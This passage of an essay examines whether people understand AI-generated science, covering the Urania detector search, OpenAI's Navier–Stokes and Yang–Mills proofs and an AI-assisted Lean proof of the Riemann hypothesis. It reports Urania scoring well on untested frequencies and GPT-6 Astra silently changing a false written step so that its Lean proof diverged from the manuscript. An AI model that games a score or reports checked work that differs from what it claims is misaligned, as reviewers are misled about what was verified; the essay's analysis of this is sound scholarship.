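The function arranges the paths in a ring and joins neighbours with crystals that are alternately horizontal and vertical. For n = 4 it gives the four-crystal experiment with the paths renumbered. For n = 2 it gives two crystals that share both paths, which is a standard laboratory source of entangled pairs.

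A physicist can verify the designs for 2, 4 and 6 photons by simulation, but the program might still fail at 8. Reading the code settles whether it does. A ring with an even number of dots has only two perfect matchings, because once the first dot is paired with its left or right neighbour, all the other pairs follow. The code does not contain this reason but makes it easier to find, which a long program full of special cases would hardly do.

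Language models can also design experiments one at a time. *Anubuddhi* (2025) describes a system that designed 13 standard optics experiments from one-line requests. The system saves physicists some programming, but people already understood those experiments.

### Detectors for gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space caused by events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them in 2015, compares laser light from two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better detector layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023 preprint; revised version in *Physical Review X*, 2025).

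The search began with a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. A mirror that lets all the light through has no effect, so changing numbers such as transparency and distance can turn the same grid into very different detectors. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. A program called Urania improved and simplified a thousand designs at a time, favouring the better ones but also trying others. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

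The simulator checked each design at 100 frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, Urania sometimes produced detectors that were sensitive only at the frequencies tested. Such a design would have been useless despite its excellent score, which is a good reason to look at how a solution works as well as how it scores.

They compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO, after first optimising Voyager's own settings for each target.

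| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs that beat Voyager | Largest simulated gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

The preprint's text gives the number of designs as 50, but its chart of the collection shows 59, which is also the sum of these categories. The average gains are smaller, for example 1.6 times for supernovae.

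All of these gains are simulated, and the main comparison leaves out thermal noise, the random jitter of the mirrors' coatings. When the researchers calculated this noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities (spaces in which light bounces between mirrors), so they had to optimise again with longer cavities. Even then, the general-purpose design would need better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. Rana Adhikari gave a much smaller figure to Quanta Magazine, saying that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive if its builders had had the program's ideas.

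### Which detector designs do people understand?

The preprint explains three designs in detail. Most of the designs the team examined pump laser light into the arms from the side, which allows weaker lasers. The general-purpose design also sends the signal through a three-kilometre filter cavity to reduce quantum noise, a method similar to one physicists published in 2001. In the supernova design, light pushes on mirrors that weigh only ten grams, which amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. To test this explanation, the researchers made the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation, and the amplification disappeared.

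The researchers call the third design, for neutron star mergers, the least intuitive, and they gave up half its sensitivity to make it simpler. So the version that people can explain does not have the best score. The preprint gives no comparable explanation for most of the other designs.

The preprint says that the researchers could explain the principles of these designs, which is hard to reconcile with their later statements. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that explaining one design took months, and that the AI was "probably" using principles Russian physicists had identified decades ago. But Krenn and Champion (2026) write in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that after half a year of analysis the team still did not understand the big picture or why the designs worked.

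A physicist may know what each cavity in a detector does and still not know why this combination beats Voyager, or what to change for a different target. Knowing what the parts do is a step towards understanding the design, but the team would also need to know the other two things to design the next detector without Urania.

### A test of understanding

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) adopt the view of the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. To test whether a machine understands a theory, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues propose that a teacher, human or machine, explain the theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately about various situations.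 If the referee cannot tell their explanations apart in quality, the teacher has understood the theory.

MELVIN and Urania could not be the teacher in this test because neither explains anything. The test is more informative with Krenn as the teacher. He would very probably pass for path identity, although nobody has run the test. A student who has learned the graph method can predict the effect of a broken crystal, and *Colloquium* shows that the idea can be taught in a review article. For the supernova detector, Krenn could teach a student to predict the effect of heavier mirrors, but both might have to run the program if the referee asked how to redesign the detector for another frequency range.

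That last possibility exposes a weakness in the test, because two equally poor explanations are also hard to tell apart. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues require "non-trivial" explanations, which presumably excludes poor ones, and they admit that some results will be unclear. They also leave aside whether the explanation is true. The test sets no limit on how long the lessons may last, so a theory that takes ten years to teach could pass.

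### Did the programs only recombine known physics?

The physicist Eric Cavalcanti told Scientific American that such solutions may look creative, but the algorithms were still far from having truly new ideas. The evidence largely supports him. MELVIN reused an arrangement from the 1990s, and the general-purpose detector resembles a scheme from 2001. The programs could not have found a new law of nature, because their simulators contain only the laws people put in.

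But a solution can be novel without involving new laws of physics. Another physicist, Aephraim Steinberg, said that, as far as he knew, nobody had thought of the generalised version of the 1990s experiments in the decades since. He added that thousands of people had worked on LIGO, so any improvement is something they all missed. The supernova detector extends a known technique in a way that its designers consider new.

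AI has also begun to help show what such experiments cannot do. *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources* (2026) cites a theorem, discovered with the AI system AlphaProof Nexus, that rules out certain high-dimensional GHZ states of photons.

The reliance on known physics probably also made the solutions easier to understand. Krenn understood MELVIN's strangest result when he recognised an experiment from the 1990s, and Adhikari's team interpreted a detector using old theory. A design with no such precedent could take much longer to follow, even if it had as few parts.

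## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

People who check a mathematical proof usually also learn why the theorem is true. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page manuscript about the motion of fluids and a computer-checked formal proof. Mathematicians soon accepted the theorem, but specialists who read the manuscript said they had learned very little from it.

### What the theorem says

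The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and people use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. The main one is Newton's second law for a continuous fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how strongly neighbouring layers resist sliding past each other) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The first two terms together give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid.

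Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can *blow up*, meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Viscosity evens out differences in speed and might always have prevented a blow-up. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a weaker sense, but not that they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

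The official problem has four versions. A and B say that smooth solutions always exist, while C and D say that they can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's system established C and D, and that the company does not intend to claim the prize. OpenAI's manuscript, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a solution in which a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid's speed becomes unbounded at time 1, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The theorem leaves open whether a fluid could blow up with no force acting on it.

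Part of the idea is easy to follow. Putting any incompressible flow, including one that blows up, into the left side of the equation gives the force that would produce that flow. So anyone can write down a flow that blows up, but the force it needs will usually become infinite too.

A much simpler equation shows how to avoid this. In u′ − u² = f, where f is the force, the function u = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. Both terms on the left equal 1/(1 − t)², so they cancel and the force is zero. If the minus sign were a plus, the force would be 2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite at t = 1. OpenAI's system had to find a fluid flow in which the infinite terms cancel well enough to leave a smooth force.

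The flow it found is a vortex that becomes thinner and faster. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the speed in the core grows roughly like 1/√τ and the volume of the core shrinks roughly like τ^(3/2), though the true exponents differ slightly. When τ falls to a ten-thousandth of its earlier value, the speed is about 100 times higher and the volume about a million times smaller. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so the core has only about a hundredth of its earlier energy, and the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays bounded.

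The cancellation fails in a ring around the core, where the vortex meets the calmer fluid outside. The construction adds small oscillating pulses there, which carry momentum and so cancel the infinite part of the force. Much of the manuscript estimates and corrects the remaining errors.

### How the agents found it

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It ran groups of *agents*, copies of an unreleased model that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored version of the internet. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours and found a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then gave that result to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents to the problem. A group of about 10,000 reached the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.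 The computing cost roughly $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes. At ten seconds per message, a person would need more than ten months without sleep to read them all. An explanation would have to describe this process to meet NIST's standard of explanation accuracy, but the manuscript presents the result instead.

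The solution's novelty is less clear. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next prize problem solved. Quanta Magazine reports that by 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had proved that a version of the Euler equations with a messy force can blow up. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also using AI to look for blow-ups. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admits, but OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs. Experts therefore expected an answer soon, but nobody had published this construction. The manuscript's survey of earlier work does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, so it does not show how the vortex differs from their work.

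### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI wrote the formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013, to prove that computer code was correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A very short Lean proof looks like this:

```lean
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
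```

The first line states that 2ab is never greater than a² + b², for any real numbers a and b. The second line is the proof. It gives a search routine the fact that (a − b)² is never negative, and the routine works out the rest. Lean turns the result into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The kernel rejects a proof with a false step, so neither the search routine nor the AI that wrote the line needs to be reliable.

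Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formal proofs were excruciatingly tedious to write until very recently. OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked the formal proof for Navier–Stokes in 17 hours.

If a proof passes the check, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel has a bug. One commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* said such bugs are rare, though another thought a swarm of AI agents might exploit one. The first commenter added that people are more likely to make a mistake in writing the formal statement. Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof.

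Errors in definitions can be easy to miss. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example that amounts to defining n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean accepts the definition and will check theorems about n even though no number satisfies it.

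Mistakes of translation also happen on a large scale. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader who examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the statements. He could not find one formalised statement without a fatal error, although all the code had passed Lean's check. The Navier–Stokes theorem was safer from such mistakes because its official statement was already well known and many people had a reason to compare it with the code.

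### What specialists could not find in the manuscript

Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that Lean had accepted the code and that mathematicians seemed to agree the result was correct. They had agreed within two weeks. But he said the paper was not written for humans and did not explain which parts were important, which were routine or how the idea might apply elsewhere. James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Buckmaster called the paper terribly written. He was a rival and had reason to be harsh, but he said much the same about the papers he and Alpöge had rushed out.

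The manuscript opens with about four pages on the physics of the vortex and an outline of about 18 pages, from which a reader can learn what the core, the ring and the pulses are for. It is harder for her to work out how to change the proof. To see whether the method could work without the outside force, for example, she would have to find every estimate that depends on the force and decide which ones she could replace. A human author would usually point out the two or three steps that took a year to find and call the rest standard. Without such guidance, she has to treat every estimate as possibly essential.

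Bad writing also used to be a sign of bad mathematics. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians were also terrible writers who emphasised the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal". He was worried about false proofs that read well. The Navier–Stokes manuscript shows that the signal can also fail the other way, because it reads badly but its theorem is almost certainly true.

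On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, and that a flood of results labelled only true or false could do more harm than good. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report in Russian, adds their concern that an idea conceived by AI never fully comes to life unless mathematicians develop it and pass it on to one another.

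OpenAI replied ten days later by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and explain new results. Hairer, who had signed the statement, joined it. The group may make the results more readable, but the company said it would not advise on how fast to pursue mathematics internally, and the medallists had objected to the speed as well.

Their claim about harm is a prediction, and a bare answer can still be worth having. Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died not knowing the answer. A bare answer also helps specialists decide what to work on, since they no longer need to try to prove that a smooth force can never cause a blow-up.

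### The written proof was not the one Lean checked

Lean had checked the formal proof, so specialists who wanted to understand the result could at least hope that the manuscript was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the manuscript with the formal proof and found that the two do not correspond. They published their objection online on 6 October.

They first show how easily this can happen. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model corrected the factorisation to (x − 1)²(x + 1) without saying so and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the valid Lean proof as support for the written argument would have been misled.

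This happens because the AI keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it, using the written proof as a guide. If a written step is false or hard to formalise, the AI can still succeed by proving the theorem another way.

One of the two examples from the Navier–Stokes manuscript concerns an estimate about undoing a derivative. The manuscript breaks a function on a two-dimensional surface into waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers, k, whose size is written |k|.

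1. If the function has m + 4 well-behaved derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4).
2. Undoing the derivative can multiply a wave by about |k|, which leaves 1/|k|^(m+3).
3. Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies it by up to |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³.
4. The number of waves with |k| close to r is roughly proportional to r. The total is therefore at most about the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite.

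So m + 4 derivatives of the original function are enough to control m derivatives of the result. The Lean code requires m + 5, because it uses a sum with 1/|k|⁴ instead of 1/|k|³. Lean has not checked the stronger written estimate. The difference is probably harmless, since the functions have derivatives of every order.

In the second example, the Lean proof departs further from the manuscript. To show that two solutions with the same force must be identical, both limit the effect of pressure far from the centre. The manuscript's limit depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the limit in the Lean code also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The manuscript cites a known theorem about certain operators. The Lean proof uses an easier special case, perhaps because it took less work to formalise, and compensates with an extra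 derivative.

Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI had described the code as a formalisation of the paper's "results", which could strictly be true even if the arguments differ. But the first example shows that even some intermediate results differ.

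Lean did not verify the text that OpenAI offered as an explanation, so a step that a specialist cannot follow may be false. If Lean had checked the written argument line by line, she would know that the step was right and that more work would be worthwhile. Instead, she has to verify the manuscript as she reads, which is the slow work that the formal proof seemed to have made unnecessary.

It also makes the work harder to divide among people. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how proof checkers let a group split a problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine them, confident that every piece is correct. Specialists could divide up the manuscript in the same way, but only if each piece of text matched a piece of checked code.

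GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes per example to find the differences. Bastounis and colleagues then had to compare the two proofs by hand, which they call highly time-consuming. Having an AI translate the Lean code back into English would not be enough, because someone would still have to check the translation.

They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any computational problem. Whether a definition makes sense can depend on whether certain equations have solutions in whole numbers, and no program can decide this in every case. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the argument concerns all possible texts and a translator handles one at a time. A human referee who met an undecidable definition would ask the author to prove that the number exists.

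### Hundreds more results

On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* counts 372 problems. According to Vedomosti, experts found some of the work impressive and some wrong or unreadable.

One manuscript claimed to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the features of a geometric shape that come from smaller shapes defined by equations. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist doing postdoctoral research in London, told the Financial Times that the result had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties. But he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet, and he thought this left everyone in a very strange position. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a second Russian account of the interview from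 late November, adds that nobody had yet checked the proof.

Kim can use a result without understanding it, but mathematicians could already do this with unproved conjectures. They often write "if the conjecture holds, then" and carry on. An unchecked proof that nobody understands lets Kim do the same with more confidence. If the proof turns out to be wrong, he will have to deal with the technical difficulties after all.

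On 26 October OpenAI announced further results and tried three ways of getting people to explain them. It simply published the new mathematics. It also published a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and asked a group that included the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to write an explanation. It let another group decide when to release the proof of the third result, which was in physics. The groups' members, not the company, would get academic credit for what they wrote.

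These groups are much like the trained intermediaries that Phillips and Przybocki suggested, and the people who proposed the hypothesis are probably as well qualified for that role as anyone. But they still have to understand the proof before they can explain it, and the arrangement does not shorten that step.

### The Yang–Mills proof

The physics result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the equations that physicists use for three of the four known forces of nature. Another Millennium Prize Problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists, meaning that the equations define a consistent mathematical object, and that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part. Its models wrote a proof by 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a critical blog post. The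 formalisation took up to five weeks, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes.

A committee of five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page written proof to itself because it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. On 10 November it said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists had checked whether the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and that they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. People outside the committee could now verify the theorem with a powerful enough computer, but could not yet read the written explanation. Within hours of the code's release, other groups began using AI agents to write explanations from it. The committee later gave in to criticism and released the manuscript, as *The Shepherds Release the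 Flock* reports.

The dispute that followed was about whether the proved statement answered the prize problem. Lean cannot settle this, so both sides could accept every line of the code and still disagree. The official description of the problem excludes proofs of "weak existence". Roughly, such a proof shows that a series of approximations has a limit, without showing that the limit behaves as the theory should. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, from the same blog, argues that OpenAI had proved only weak existence. The committee judged that the proof had solved the first part of the problem.

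Edward Witten, who helped to write the official description, called the proof a very important milestone but did not expect it to change how physicists work. He said it built on a difficult programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. This connection may help specialists who know Balaban's papers to understand the proof, because it gives them a familiar place to start. Krenn and his colleagues understood MELVIN's strangest design in a similar way, once they recognised an older experiment in it.

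### Does a proof have to be surveyable?

Philosophers argued about proofs that nobody can read long before AI wrote any. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They reduced the problem to a large number of cases and had a computer check them, which was far too much work for a person to repeat by hand.

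In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko held that a proof should be convincing, formalisable and *surveyable*, meaning that a person can check it from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof. He concluded that mathematicians who accept the theorem accept something like an experiment as part of a proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes a valid step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form, and is better only because people have evidence that computers are reliable.

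Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes it a proof. On his view, a computer gives them another way to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that ordinary proofs had always rested on some empirical assumptions, for instance that somebody had done a long calculation correctly.

Lean makes these replies stronger. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust programs written for one theorem, whereas a reader of a Lean proof has to trust her own reading of the statement and a small kernel that thousands of other proofs have tested. This is better evidence of truth than most human proofs get, since referees sometimes miss errors.

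But Teller's reply is about verification, and he could grant all of this while admitting that nobody had learned why the theorem holds. The four-colour proof explained more than its reputation suggests, because Appel and Haken had written the argument that reduced all maps to a list of cases, so people knew what the computer was doing and why it was enough. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI released one text that a person could survey and another that a computer had checked.

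The manuscript also shows that a proof can be surveyable without being understood. A specialist can check every step in 166 pages and still not know which ones matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and that this is fine. But someone can explain each part of such a paper, which may not be true of the manuscript. Buzzard set a higher standard in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea.

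Nobody seems to have reached that point with the Navier–Stokes proof. Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, and mathematicians were still trying to follow it two months after its release, Hindustan Times reports. Two months is not yet a long time, since great human proofs can also run to hundreds of pages and take months of explaining before experts trust them, as Fortune notes. Their authors, though, are usually there to answer questions.

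## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. There was no manuscript for specialists to try to read, as there had been with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Within about a day, outsiders had confirmed the theorem by computer, but nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the whole proof.

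### What the hypothesis says

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers spread out along the number line. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. For a trillion it gives about 37.6 billion, and it misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. Lowell Schoenfeld gave an exact limit in 1976:

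error < √x · ln x / (8π), for every x of at least 2,657.

For a trillion, this allows an error of about 1.1 million, so the formula's error there is well within the limit. Until November, nobody could rule out an error above the limit for numbers too big to check.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the *zeta function*, which starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to every complex number s except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version, which makes a similar claim about the Dirichlet L-functions. These related functions describe, for instance, how the primes are distributed among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9.

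The proof was new, but mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true. Few people expected a proof soon. In March, Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the problem would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI. It also reports that expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October Tao thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, settled a problem that experts had expected to be solved next.

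People could use the theorem at once. Gary Miller's 1976 test for whether a number n is prime, for example, is certain to be right only if the generalised hypothesis holds. In that case, as Eric Bach later showed, trying every value up to 2(ln n)² is enough, which for a 100-digit number means about 106,000 short calculations. A computer that ran them all on 19 November had produced very strong evidence that the number was prime. With Alpöge's theorem, the same calculations are a proof. (There are other ways to prove that a number is prime, so little changes in practice.)

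### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation for it was false. But his employer stood to gain from the claim, which came with nothing a referee could read, so checks by outsiders mattered a great deal.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had proposed four questions about any Lean proof written by AI: whether the formal statement matches the original problem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel (summarised in Torres, 2026, *No. 035*).

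On the statement, Alpöge could use one that other people had written. Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library of mathematics, already contained the Riemann hypothesis from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
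```

In words, the statement is that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes s = 1 explicitly because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where the function is normally undefined. A reader also has to trust the definition of `riemannZeta`. Loeffler and Stoll had used the same theory to prove a classic theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong. They finished before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have weakened the statement to suit Claude.

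Compiling the code mostly took computing power. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and dozens of others also compiled them, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Lean code can compile and still prove the wrong thing, for instance by redefining the zeta function or assuming the hypothesis itself. Two programs, comparator and con-leche, showed that the theorem Alpöge and Claude had proved matched the one in Mathlib. Sutherland also confirmed that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

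To guard against a bug in Lean's kernel, the checkers also ran the proof through independently written programs. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche just over three. A third program, lean4lean, ran out of steps on five files but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche and another program, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The checkers worked from an export that could not run as a program, in case the original files contained malicious code.

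On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. One of Sutherland's checks, a rerun of the complete export through Lean's official kernel, was still running the next day, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). This hardly matters, since several independent checkers had already finished. The certified result covers all the Dirichlet L-functions but not the broader families for which mathematicians expect the same to hold.

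On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that, under the prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, mathematicians must generally accept it, and at least two years must pass.

### What Alpöge did not yet understand

Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His description of them came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He said the Lean code should settle any doubt, and that he planned to understand the argument and write it up properly.

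Some specialists thought Alpöge released the proof too early. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal said that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. Tao pointed out that there was at least a human author to consult. That is an advantage over a proof by 10,000 agents, but a limited one, because Alpöge was least able to explain the steps that most needed it.

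The note is also the source of a widely repeated page count. Alpöge said that he had published only Lean because a written version would be unreadable, and added in a footnote that he had amused himself by trying to write one and had reached more than 250,000 pages. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* then reported that the complete proof is over 250,000 pages long. Alpöge later called the figure "a joke", though Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* seems unsure whether to believe him. Either way, the figure is a poor measure of how much there is to understand. The code alone would fill about 350,000 pages at 50 lines a page, and most of it turned out to be unnecessary.

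### The idea of the proof

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar theorem in a simpler setting. That theorem is about the number of solutions of an equation when only remainders after division by a prime p matter. For example, y² = x³ + x has three solutions when p = 5, with x equal to 0, 2 or 3 and y equal to 0 each time. According to the theorem, the number of solutions to this equation differs from p by at most 2√p for any odd prime p, which is about 4.5 for p = 5. As with the primes, the error is at most about the size of a square root.

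Stepanov's method uses an extra polynomial. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, and a repeated zero counts more than once. In (x − 2)³, for example, the zero at x = 2 has *multiplicity* 3. Suppose there are N solutions and one can build a polynomial, not zero everywhere, with a zero of multiplicity m at each of them. Then

N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D/m.

With D = 60 and m = 10, there are at most six solutions. The hard part is making m large while keeping D small. Mathematicians can use calculus to prove the multiplicity, roughly because a zero that repeats m times is also a zero of the polynomial's first m − 1 derivatives. But nobody can take the derivative of a whole number, so this step has no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes.

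The substitute, according to Alpöge's note, is a chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift is an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another with different symmetries. Each lift takes the place of multiplicity in Stepanov's argument, a step Alpöge expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge says he steered the search to the right setting and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, which is about the square root of the size of the sum over primes being bounded. A sum of size one trillion would need about a million lifts.

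This outline may be wrong, because it relies on the part of the note where Alpöge describes the code. He said that part might make no sense, and the checkers accepted only the code itself.

### From 17 million lines to a 45-page outline

People began shortening and explaining the proof almost immediately. Most of the dates and lengths below come from Dehaye (2026), *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, and McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*.

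| Date | Text | Length | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November | Original Lean proof | About 17.4 million lines | Alpöge and Claude |
| Draft out by 22 November | First exposition | 265 pages | Claude, Codex and Gemini, directed by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo |
| 25 November | Readable Lean edition | About 300,000 or 478,000 lines | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude |
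| 26 November | Original after trimming | 13.7 million lines | The Lean community |
| By 30 November | Outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages | Rubinstein |
| By 30 November | Readable account | 73 pages | Claude, directed by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University |

The two figures for the readable edition probably reflect different ways of counting, such as whether they include comments and supporting files. McBurnett says it is 58 times shorter than the original, while Dehaye says it is 29 times shorter, apparently compared with the trimmed version. At 50 lines a page, even the lower line count comes to 6,000 pages.

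Defector reports that someone also produced a version of only 76,000 lines by "golfing", programmers' term for making code as short as possible regardless of readability. This version is about a quarter as long as the readable one and presumably much harder to follow. Muggleton and colleagues found something similar on a tiny scale, when students did worst on the short definition of "ancestor".

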